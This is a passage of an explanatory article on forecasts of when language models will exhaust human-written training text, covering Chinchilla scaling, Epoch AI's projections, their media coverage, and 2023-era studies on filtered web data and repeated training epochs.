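# How forecasts of running out of human text treat synthetic data

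## What a data-exhaustion forecast calculates

A data-exhaustion forecast estimates the year in which the largest language model will be trained on all the usable text that people have written and made public. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and developers have improved these programs largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Developers' demand for text grows far faster than people write it, so if both trends continue, demand will catch up with supply. The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) originally predicted that high-quality text would run out in the mid-2020s, and a June 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028.

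### Tokens, parameters and compute

Forecasters measure text in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads. One token is about 0.8 of an English word, so a 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens. The exact number depends on the software that splits the text. Villalobos and colleagues found roughly two to five characters per token across several common versions of that software, on material as varied as web pages, computer code and Chinese poetry. That variation is small compared with the other uncertainties in the forecasts.

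The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The cost of training is its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed how to get from one to the other. To process a single token, a model with N parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the same calculation to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations again, 4N. Each token therefore costs about 6N, and a run over D tokens costs

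C = 6ND.

The formula leaves out some smaller terms, such as the operations that depend on how long a passage the model reads at once. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for any given token, N has to mean the active parameters. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them per token. In a table of training runs, Epoch AI lists it at 15.5 tokens per total parameter and 484 per active parameter.

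In C = 6ND, D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. Dataset size, which forecasters track over time, counts only distinct tokens. Our World in Data (2026) gives the example of a student who goes through the same 100 bird photos several times but still has a dataset of 100. One full pass through the data is called an epoch, and the two counts are equal when a training run lasts a single epoch. Most runs in Epoch AI's table are single-epoch. LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model from Meta, comes close, with 1.4 trillion tokens processed, about 1.3 trillion of them distinct.

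### Why bigger models need more text

Researchers judge training by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, but that returns diminish if either the model or the dataset stays fixed while the other grows. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. The models of the next two years followed this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

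Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer, and the exhaustion forecasts rest on it. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results to a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen too little text. Enlarging the model does not reduce the third term, so a developer who keeps adding parameters while the dataset stays fixed is eventually only shrinking a term that is already small. The two exponents are close to each other, so the best use of a larger budget is to raise N and D in about equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed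 the earlier result partly to a training schedule that Kaplan's group had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

Chinchilla, the model trained to test the prediction, used the same compute budget as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's count, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule for compute-optimal training, which splits a fixed training budget between model size and data to get the lowest loss.

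With that rule, compute alone determines how much text a run needs. If D = 20N, then N = D/20. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives

D = √(20C/6).

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the level at which Epoch's 2024 projection has the text running out. Twenty times that, divided by six, is about 1.67 × 10²⁹, and the square root is about 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or some 410 trillion tokens. The matching model would have about 20 trillion parameters. Smaller budgets work out as follows:

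| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal parameters | Compute-optimal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 410 trillion |

The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Under the 2020 rule, it would have required about 3.5 times as much. If we extrapolate from GPT-3 at that slower rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need fewer than 8 trillion tokens, about a fiftieth of the figure in the table. A forecast based on the 2020 rule would therefore not have predicted a shortage this decade.

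The rule of 20 is extrapolated a long way here, but a moderate error in it does not change the calculation much. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla study were ambiguous, with differences of up to 15.2 percent between readings. They refitted the data under each reading, and the best ratio stayed near 20. It drifted down by roughly 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, though with wide error bars. The run in the example uses nearly five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute than Chinchilla. If the drift continued that far, the ratio would fall to between 14 and 17, but the text required would fall by less than a fifth, because only the square root of the ratio enters the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues saw hints of an error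 in the other direction. At high compute budgets, the best model may be smaller than their fit implies, and would then need more text.

### Two curves and a date

Each forecast plots two curves over time, the supply of text and the size of the largest dataset that any developer uses. The forecast date is where the curves cross.

The supply curve starts from the data stock, the number of tokens of public, human-written text that exist at a given time. Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise low in quality, so the forecaster removes that part and multiplies the rest by the number of times a developer can usefully train on it. The result is the effective stock. For example, suppose the web held 500 trillion tokens, a fifth of them were good enough to use, and training on those four times was as useful as training once on four times as much text. The effective stock would be 400 trillion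 tokens, although only 100 trillion of them would be distinct.

The formula above can turn a projection of training compute into a demand curve. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put the growth of compute for pre-training (the main phase of training, on general text) at fourfold a year and the growth of web text at 3 percent a year. Fourfold growth in compute means that compute-optimal datasets double each year. At those rates, a stock sixteen times the size of today's largest dataset would last a little over four years, and doubling the stock would add about one year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the web's growth as roughly linear, but any growth that slow gives much the same answer.

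A forecaster can also skip the scaling law and extrapolate from past dataset sizes, which tends to give a steeper curve. According to a trend page from Epoch AI, language datasets are growing 3.7-fold a year. That pace is hard to sustain for long, because if compute grew fourfold a year and datasets 3.7-fold, models could grow by only about 8 percent a year.

The exhaustion date is the year in which the largest dataset becomes as large as the effective stock. Epoch calls this full utilization. Neither size is known exactly, so the calculation gives a range of possible years, and the year quoted in headlines is the median.

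At the crossing, a single training run uses all the usable text, repeated as many times as the forecaster allows. The next run can use the same text again, but its dataset cannot grow at the old pace. News coverage tended to obscure this. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text*, an Associated Press story about the revised forecast, opened by warning that AI systems could soon "run out of what keeps making them smarter". The forecasters, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), were more careful in *Will we run out of data?*, their web summary of the revision. They wrote that full use of the stock would not necessarily halt progress, since developers could train larger models on the same text, find other kinds of data or learn to get more out of each token.

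Demand also may not follow its curve up to the crossing. All the Chinchilla runs used less than one pass through their data, so the rule of 20 describes what a developer should do when fresh text is plentiful. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) calls this a "data-abundance assumption". The assumption fails as text becomes scarce, and a sensible developer would stop following the rule before the text ran out. The exhaustion date is best read as the date by which developers must have changed their current practices.

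### Where the assumptions enter

Forecasters have to decide which text is usable. A strict forecaster might count only books, scientific papers and encyclopedias, while a generous one might include any web page that passes an automatic filter, or even private messages. There is no standard measure of quality, so Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition in which one dataset is better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. Forecasters also have to decide how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. Allowing five passes instead of one makes the effective stock five times as large.

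On the demand side, the main choice is how large a model to train for a given amount of text. The 20 in the formula can be any ratio k:

D = √(kC/6).

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, at a ratio above 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 is the best ratio only for lowering the loss within a fixed training budget, which leaves out the cost of running the model. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, so a developer with many customers may accept a slightly worse model than its training budget could produce. Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, had 214 tokens per parameter. Forecasters express overtraining as a multiple of the optimal ratio. With the same compute, fivefold overtraining uses √5 (about 2.2) times as much text and a model smaller by the same factor.

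Undertraining is the reverse, where a developer trains a larger model on less text than is compute-optimal. GPT-3, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter, was undertrained by later standards, though its developers were not trying to save text. A developer short of text might undertrain a model on purpose, using extra compute to make up for the missing data.

The last choice is whether to count synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written from scratch or rephrased from something a person wrote. Developers may also have a model produce many attempts at a problem and keep those that pass a check, such as a program that runs correctly. By the arithmetic behind C = 6ND, generating a token takes about 2N operations, a third of the number needed to train a model of the same size on one token. If synthetic data could replace human writing, supply would no longer depend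 on how much people write and could grow along with compute. The two curves might then never cross. Villalobos and colleagues left generated text out of their stock, so their published dates apply only to human text.

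## The 2022 projection: high-quality text used up by 2026

A popular early version of the argument came from the blogger nostalgebraist. In "chinchilla's wild implications" (2022), nostalgebraist combined the Chinchilla scaling law with an estimate of how much high-quality text existed, and argued that a shortage of text would soon hold back larger language models. According to Villalobos and colleagues, nostalgebraist found too little text to train a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest such model would have 112 billion parameters and be trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens.

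Some of the numbers behind the post later proved unreliable. Nostalgebraist had used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their loss formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data from the published plots and found that those constants fit it poorly. The constants were also inconsistent with the 20-to-1 ratio that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. The corrected fit has a larger exponent on the data term, so the penalty for too little text shrinks faster as a developer adds more, which affects estimates of how much a shortage would hurt. But the corrected fit does agree with the 20-to-1 ratio, so the demand for text still grows with the square root of compute, and the argument that text would run short depends on little else.

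The post described a limit on size but didn't say when it would be reached. In the first version of their paper, from October 2022, Villalobos and colleagues set out to estimate that date by modelling how the supply of text and the size of datasets would change over time.

### The supply of text

Villalobos and colleagues counted words rather than tokens, and made separate estimates for high-quality and low-quality text. They knew of no research on the trade-off between the two, so they looked at what developers chose to train on, which was usually books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. Their working definition of high-quality text was text that, like the text in these sources, people had already checked for usefulness, for example by reviewing papers or voting for links on Reddit.

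Three existing datasets served as models: The Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the training data of Google's PaLM. About half of a typical mix was web pages and other user-generated text. Books made up 15 to 20 percent and scientific papers 10 to 20 percent, with smaller shares of code and news. The team then estimated how much text existed in three of these categories:

- **Books:** 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words. One of the two estimates behind this range assumed 10 to 30 million digital books of 100,000 words each.
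- **Scientific papers:** 0.6 to 1 trillion words, from up to 170 million papers with an average length of 6,000 words.
- **Code:** 0.32 to 4.2 trillion "words", from archives of public software, with a terabyte of source code counted as 200 billion words.

The team estimated the total stock of high-quality text from the number of words in books, papers and code, which it assumed would make up 30 to 50 percent of a high-quality dataset. It did not estimate good web text directly. If the three sources came to 3.6 trillion words and made up 40 percent of the dataset, for instance, the total would be 9 trillion. The paper's median estimate was also 9 trillion words, with a 90 percent interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The median is about 11 trillion tokens, eight times as many as Chinchilla's developers used.

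With this method, the scarcest sources determine the estimated stock. Finding twice as much good web text would not have raised the estimate, because the training mix also had to include books, papers and code in proportion. The 9 trillion words are best understood as the most text developers could have used while keeping their 2022 mix. The web might have held far more text that was good enough to train on.

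For low-quality text, the team built five models of the total stock and combined them. The figures below are in trillions of words.

| Model | Main assumptions | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | People produce 5,000–20,000 words a day, and devices record 0.5–50% of them | 146,000 | 34,100–428,000 |
| Internet users | Each user writes 10,000–100,000 words a year | 2,010 | 647–6,280 |
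| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs hold 5–40% of the internet's text | 441 | 121–1,460 |
| Indexed websites | Tens of billions of sites hold 500–50,000 words each | 221 | 52–6,530 |
| Common Crawl | A public archive of web pages adds 8–44 trillion words a year | 96 | 45–284 |
| Combined | | 741 | 69–71,300 |

The combined interval covers three orders of magnitude, and its upper end comes from the two models that Villalobos and colleagues trusted least. They suggested that a single rich company such as Google could very likely get about 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. The upper part of the range goes well beyond public text, since reaching 10,000 trillion words would take a worldwide effort over several years, with practices such as recording every text message, phone call and video meeting.

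Neither stock grows quickly. For user-generated text, the team multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and assumed that each user's output stays constant. This type of curve fit the history of Reddit posts better than a simple exponential did. The combined low-quality stock grows by about 7 percent a year at first and by 1 percent a year at the end of the century. Experts' output depends more on how much society spends on research and the arts, so the team assumed that the high-quality stock grows with the world economy, at 4 to 5 percent a year.

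### Two projections of demand

The largest language dataset in the team's records held about 2 trillion words. Dataset sizes had been growing about 69 percent a year, doubling every 15.8 months (interval 11.2 to 20.9 months). The first projection continues this trend.

The second allows for limits on compute. It uses an earlier projection by Epoch AI, in which the compute for the largest training runs keeps doubling every six months before slowing towards the older pace of roughly 20 months, in line with Moore's law. The slowdown begins 8 to 18 years after 2022, probably towards the early end of that range. Villalobos and colleagues converted compute into dataset size with the Chinchilla rule, under which text grows with the square root of compute. Datasets therefore double every year while compute doubles every six months, and every 40 months once compute takes 20 months to double.

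Villalobos and colleagues then calculated the probability of exhaustion in each year. The table gives the median dates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. A date of 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

| Stock | Historical trend | Compute-based |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5–2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |

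A rough hand calculation reproduces the dates for high-quality text. The 2-trillion-word dataset belonged to FLAN, a Google model from September 2021. Growing from 2 trillion to 9 trillion words takes a little over two doublings, or 34 months at the historical rate, ending in July 2024. For the compute-based date, the formula C = 6D²/20 gives about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a compute-optimal run on 11 trillion tokens. Epoch AI projected 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025. Projected compute reaches half that level one doubling earlier, in mid-2024, a few months after the published median.

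The same method works less well for low-quality text. With the median compute path, demand reaches the stock in about 2034, while the published median is 2040.5. The compute projection is very uncertain by then, since it already ranges from 10^26.7 to 10^29.5 FLOP in 2030. The published median is probably later because it reflects paths on which growth slows early. Even on the paper's own assumptions, the dates for low-quality text deserve much less confidence than those for high-quality text.

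Villalobos and colleagues concluded that high-quality text would be exhausted "likely before 2026". That date is near the upper end of the intervals, but both medians fall in 2024, so later accounts of the paper sometimes give 2024 and sometimes 2026. The intervals are narrow partly because demand was growing so fast that doubling the stock would have postponed the historical date by only about 16 months. Another reason is that they cover only uncertainty about the numbers in the model, not the chance that developers would change their practices.

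### Repetition, model size and synthetic data

Villalobos and colleagues defined dataset size as the number of unique datapoints, counting each word as one datapoint. They did not multiply the stock of text by the number of times a model could usefully train on it, so the projected date is when a single model would have trained on every suitable word at least once.

The compute-based projection also assumes that every developer follows the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training data. This excludes both overtraining and undertraining, even though undertraining is the obvious response to a shortage. The historical projection has no explicit ratio of tokens to parameters, but it also doesn't account for how scarcity could change developers' behavior before the stock runs out.

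Villalobos and colleagues mentioned synthetic data only in their list of limitations. They wrote that it "could make the stock of data virtually infinite", but that they were uncertain about its usefulness and cost. *Will we run out of ML data?*, a 2022 summary by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues on Epoch's website, said that a more realistic model should account for synthetic data and improvements in data efficiency. It also noted that developers had already trained some language models on synthetic data. The 2024 revision gave fuller reasons for leaving it out.

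The team probably could not have put a number on synthetic data in 2022. But leaving it out matters more than an error in the number of books or the length of a scientific paper. Such an error moves the date by months, whereas a good substitute for human text would remove the projected shortage altogether.

The other limitations on the list also point towards a later date. Models might learn more from each word, compute might grow more slowly than projected, or researchers might find a way of scaling that needs less text. Models could draw on images and video as well as writing. New technology could produce new data, such as road video from self-driving cars, and governments or large companies could pay for more. Better automatic filters might find high-quality text inside the low-quality stock. Villalobos and colleagues listed nothing that would bring the date forward, although overtraining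 would have done so. If we take their list seriously, the published medians are closer to the earliest plausible dates than to the middle of the range.

### A 20 percent chance of a slowdown

At the end of the web summary, Villalobos and colleagues estimate a chance of about 20 percent that a lack of training data would significantly slow the scaling of machine-learning models by 2040, with scaling measured by training compute. The number came from a poll of some members of the Epoch team, whose answers were combined with a geometric mean. For three answers, this is the cube root of their product, so answers of 5, 20 and 80 percent would give 20 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 35. The estimate summarizes those members' opinions and is not determined by where the two curves cross.

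The projection that high-quality text would run out in 2024 is compatible with the poll's one-in-five chance of a slowdown by 2040, because only the projection assumes that current trends in using and producing data continue and that nobody makes a major advance in data efficiency. The team itself called these conditions unrealistic. Poll respondents could allow for developers adapting, and the summary gives reasons to expect this. Unlabeled text had never been scarce before, so researchers had had little reason to use it efficiently and probably had many easy improvements left to find.

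The two estimates also concern different events. Training compute can keep growing after the high-quality text is used up, since a developer can turn to lower-quality text or larger models. A shortage of chips or money might also slow that growth before a shortage of data does. If that had happened in 2030, it would not have counted as a slowdown caused by data.

Together, the two numbers suggest that the Epoch team expected the trend in dataset sizes to break but thought developers would probably find a way to keep scaling. The 20 percent figure is rough, since the poll was small and gave no threshold for "significantly". Still, it is a better guide than the exhaustion date to what most readers wanted to know, which was whether AI progress was about to slow down.

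### How the early date spread

News reports repeated the projection's date but left out most of its conditions. In November 2023, a year after the projection appeared, Inquirer Technology's *Experts warn AI is running out of training data* said that systems like ChatGPT might run out of training data by 2026, and that this could reduce the capabilities of existing AI tools. Nothing in the projection supports the second claim, since a shortage of new text can limit future models but does not make existing ones worse.

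The 2024 date reached a much wider audience in April 2024 through the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The editors wrote in a highlighted section that computer scientists "could deplete the stock of high-quality language data by 2024". They reprinted Epoch's table of medians and intervals, including a pair of dates for images, and credited it to "Epoch, 2023", although the projection dated from the autumn of 2022. One of the two medians for high-quality text, 2024.1, had already passed by then.

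The editors left out the 20 percent estimate and the warning about unrealistic assumptions. They discussed synthetic data as a possible answer to the shortage, then described experiments in which models trained mainly on generated data produced an increasingly narrow range of outputs. A reader would reasonably have concluded that text was about to run out and that the main substitute did not work.

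The Information, a technology news site, repeated the forecast that high-quality text would probably run out "sometime this year" and called the timeline worrying, though its reporter added that there was evidence the situation was less serious. On 16 April, the same week that Stanford's report came out, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla corrected the date in an interview with Semafor. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported that Epoch had already changed its estimate and was preparing a new paper. Sevilla now expected there to be enough public text "five or six years from now", which would be 2029 or 2030. By then people were also attributing the projection to Stanford, and the article opens by calling it a Stanford study.

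Sevilla attributed the later date to supply. The earlier analysis had counted only high-quality text, and Epoch had become less sure that developers needed to restrict themselves to it. A broader range of text might be somewhat less useful but still enough to keep scaling going. Sevilla also told Quach that training data was growing by 200 percent a year, compared with the roughly 69 percent used in the 2022 paper. Faster growth would make the text run out sooner, so Epoch's estimate of the usable stock must have grown a great deal for the date to move five years later. The 2022 paper had in a sense allowed for this, because its table already showed low-quality text lasting into the 2030s. Stanford's editors had printed those dates too, but the news coverage was about the earlier one.

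After Epoch revised its forecast, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported the new range of 2026 to 2032 and said it differed "slightly" from the earlier estimate, although the median had moved by four years. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated the range and added that it held "under certain assumptions".

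## The 2023 experiments on filtered web text and repeated data

The 2022 estimate of about 11 trillion high-quality tokens assumed that developers would keep their usual mix of curated and web text and train on each word only once. Experiments in 2023 undermined both assumptions. Models trained on carefully filtered web pages did as well as those trained on curated mixes, and models could learn almost as much from several passes through the same text as from fresh text. Both results increase the stock of usable text, but researchers still disagree about how much repetition adds.

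### Web text without the books

Developers mixed in curated sources because they believed web text alone produced weaker models. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They were building Falcon, a family of open models, and expected to need trillions of tokens, more than hand curation could easily supply. So they built a dataset from Common Crawl alone and left out Wikipedia and other standard curated sources.

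Their software first blocked a list of 4.6 million adult or fraudulent sites, extracted the main text of each remaining page and discarded pages that were not in English. Simple rules then removed spam, repetitive pages and stray lines such as navigation buttons. About 23 percent of the original documents remained. Finally, the software deduplicated the text by dropping near-identical pages and cutting any run of more than 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere. This removed about half of the remaining text and left 5 trillion tokens.

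The team compared the datasets by training identical small models on each and averaging each model's accuracy across six language tasks. The table gives these averages in percent.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (curated mix) | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| C4 (older web dataset) | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| RefinedWeb, unfiltered | 52.7 | 57.4 |
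| RefinedWeb, filtered but not deduplicated | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| RefinedWeb, final version | 56.2 | 59.8 |

Unfiltered web text gave the worst results in the table, so the filtered text's better results came from the cleaning. Cleaning also explains part of filtered web text's advantage over The Pile. When the team ran The Pile through the same filters and deduplication, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4 to 55.2 percent, which closed about two thirds of the gap. Web text therefore may not be better than equally clean curated text, but the size of the stock depends only on whether web text is about as good.

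The result held in larger runs. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, matched GPT-3 models of similar compute and beat public models trained on The Pile. The team's own model trained on The Pile also did worse, so differences in training set-up probably do not explain the gap. The tests covered reading, common sense and inference, but not writing code. Falcon's developers still used some curated text. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) lists a training mix of 3.5 trillion tokens, 84 percent from the web and 16 percent from curated sources. In 2022, web pages and other user-generated text made up about half of a typical mix.

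Villalobos and colleagues had already left room for about 5.5 trillion tokens of web text, half of their 11 trillion total, so RefinedWeb's size does not by itself contradict their 2022 estimate. But the limit on the total changes if a developer can add web pages without adding books and papers in proportion. The stock then depends on how much of the web passes a good filter, and the RefinedWeb team had found 5 trillion tokens in a single language with fairly strict rules.

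### How much of the web is worth keeping

Penedo and colleagues kept everything that passed their rules. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers should discard more. They started with 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already gone through rule-based filters. A model with 52 billion parameters then gave each passage a perplexity score, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low for predictable text. The team trained new models on the lowest, middle or highest-scoring 10 to 70 percent of the data.

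Training on the middle half worked best, giving a model with 124 million parameters 0.97 percent lower perplexity on held-out web text than training on the full dataset. The middle 30 percent did nearly as well, with a 0.80 percent improvement, while the most predictable passages made poor training data. With 1.5 billion parameters, pruning improved perplexity by up to 1.5 percent. These gains are small, since a 1 percent fall in perplexity lowers the loss by only about 0.01. At the larger size, even random pruning sometimes beat the full dataset, so the choice of passages may not account for the whole gain.

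The smaller models in the experiment all trained for 33 billion tokens, or about 4.4 passes over the full dataset. A model trained on half of the data therefore made nearly nine passes over that half, and one trained on 30 percent made more than fourteen. Training on fewer, better passages with more repetition worked slightly better than training on twice as much text with less repetition.

Penedo and colleagues' work on RefinedWeb meant that forecasters no longer had to limit the stock of text to the supply of books and papers. But Marion and colleagues showed that much of the web text that passes an ordinary filter adds little to training. A forecaster who starts from the whole web should therefore discount the stock for quality, and can halve it without assuming that models get worse.

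### What a repeated token is worth

Most large language models before 2023 trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating just 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) studied the milder case of repeating the whole dataset evenly.

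For the 2023 paper "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models", researchers trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 passes through the same text. They used text from C4 and reshuffled it after every pass. In some experiments they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the size of the model and the number of passes. In others they fixed the compute and replaced fresh text with repeated text. The largest comparison used a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 178 billion training tokens. When only 44 billion of those tokens were unique and the model went through them four times, its final loss was 0.5 percent higher than when all the tokens were unique. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, up to about four passes made no significant difference to the scores.

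To describe what happens after more passes, the team assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If a pass loses a share δ of its value each time, U unique tokens repeated R times are worth

D' = U + (1−δ)U + (1−δ)²U + … + (1−δ)^R U.

D' is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful in a single pass. The sum is close to a simpler expression:

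D' = U + U·R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

R\* is (1−δ)/δ. The team fitted a value of 15.39 to 182 of its runs, so each pass is worth about 94 percent of the previous one. R counts repeats after the first pass, so R = 3 for four passes. The formula then gives D' = U × (1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39))), or 3.73U. The table shows other cases.

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
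|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 5.27 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 7.81 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 10.58 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 16.39 | 0 |

Training on the same text four times has 7 percent less effect than training once on four times as much fresh text. This shortfall barely raises the loss, because the part of the loss due to limited data falls only with about the cube root of the amount of data. Matching the effect of five times as much fresh text takes between five and six passes. Epoch's 2024 revision multiplied the stock of text by a gain of this kind.

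The evidence for the first few passes is stronger than the evidence for the upper limit of 16 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra passes had made the model worse, because their formula can represent repeated text losing all its value but not harming the model. They also noted that the formula badly underestimated the loss of models that failed partway through training, such as those trained for 44 passes.

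The formula for D' also leaves out part of the loss from repetition. The team discounted parameters as well as data, reasoning that a model far too large for its unique text cannot use all of its capacity. If a developer sizes a model for the total number of tokens processed in five passes, it has about five times as many parameters as the unique text would call for, but the fitted discount makes them worth only 3.8 times as many. When the team fitted the same runs without a discount on parameters, R\* fell from 15.39 to 2.92, and the fit was only slightly worse. At 2.92, five passes are worth 3.2 times the unique text, and no number of passes is worth more than 3.9 times. A forecaster who uses the higher constant but ignores the parameter discount will overstate the gain from repetition.

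Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace up to half of the text with Python code without hurting performance on ordinary language tasks. They suggested that doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes over it would be about as good as having eight times as much text. But a forecaster cannot apply this to the whole web. Villalobos and colleagues had already counted code in their stock, and they estimated that the code came to no more than 4.2 trillion words, which is too little to double a stock of 100 trillion tokens.

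Their filtering results show that researchers had not settled on how to measure text quality. Keeping only the quarter of the text with the lowest perplexity helped, although Marion and colleagues got poor results from low-perplexity text. Penedo and colleagues had found steady gains from deduplication, but it did not help here on the benchmark tasks. The teams used different scoring models and raw data, so none of their cut-offs can be used as a general estimate of how much web text is usable.

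### When repetition does harm

Xue, Fu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023). They trained three sizes of T5, an older type of language model that fills in masked words, each for the same number of steps. One version was trained on about 34 billion tokens once, while others were trained on 537 million tokens 64 times or 134 million tokens 256 times.

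Models trained on heavily repeated data did worse. The smallest model's accuracy at predicting masked words fell from 64.6 to 61.7 percent with 256 passes over the same data, and it remained behind after further training on a question-answering task. Repetition harmed larger models more. The largest T5, trained on 134 million tokens, used more compute than the next size down trained on four times as much text, but did worse. Replacing web pages with Wikipedia did not prevent the damage, so better text cannot necessarily be repeated more often without harm. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped considerably but needed careful tuning in large models.

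These results are compatible with four passes over the same text being nearly as good as training on new text, because Xue and colleagues tested nothing between 1 and 64 passes. They do rule out treating repetition as an unlimited source of data. Under the formula for D', 64 passes would be worth about 16 times the unique text and would do no harm, but in practice a developer who repeated a small dataset that often could end up with a worse model than one who stopped earlier.

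More recently, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) included the harm from repetition in the formula. It treats repeated tokens as fresh and adds a separate penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns the details of its training text at the expense of its performance on other text. The penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, and it is steeper for large models and small datasets. The number of useful passes therefore has a maximum, after which more repetition shrinks the effective stock of text in a forecast.

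### Whether one limit fits every dataset

Four passes over the data became the usual rule of thumb. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes this as a widely cited limit but cites Phi-4, a Microsoft model that gained from up to 12 passes over synthetic data, as an exception. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, November 2025) challenged Muennighoff and colleagues' use of a single R\* for datasets of every size.

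The argument starts with linear regression, a much simpler model for which the value of repetition can be calculated directly. If the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, stays constant, the error remaining after one pass over N examples is roughly proportional to log(N)/N. Many passes over the same examples reduce the error to a floor proportional to 1/N, which depends on the noise in those examples. Reaching that floor in a single pass would take about log N times as many examples. This factor grows with N, so a larger dataset can benefit from more passes.

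Yan and colleagues then trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, for 100 passes each, and compared the results with a run on 200 billion fresh tokens. They looked for the number of passes at which the total text read, counting repeats, was equivalent to only three quarters as much fresh text. This number was about 0.80 log N + 5.21, where N is the dataset size in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, this is about four passes for the smallest dataset and nearly six for the largest. The 2023 formula gives about 11 passes for a dataset of any size.

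Extrapolated to 100 trillion tokens, the rule would allow about 14 passes (or 9 with logarithms to base ten). This estimate may not hold, since the dataset would be 50,000 times the size of the largest one tested. The theory also assumes a constant learning rate, whereas developers usually lower the rate during training. In the linear case, a single pass with a falling rate can come within a constant factor of the floor, so the gain from repetition is bounded however large the dataset is.

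Model size may matter more than either of these. Yan and colleagues used the same model for every dataset size, so their larger datasets also provided more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong (2026) separated dataset size from text per parameter in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes, and compared each repeated run with a single pass over the same text and with a run of equal length on fresh text.

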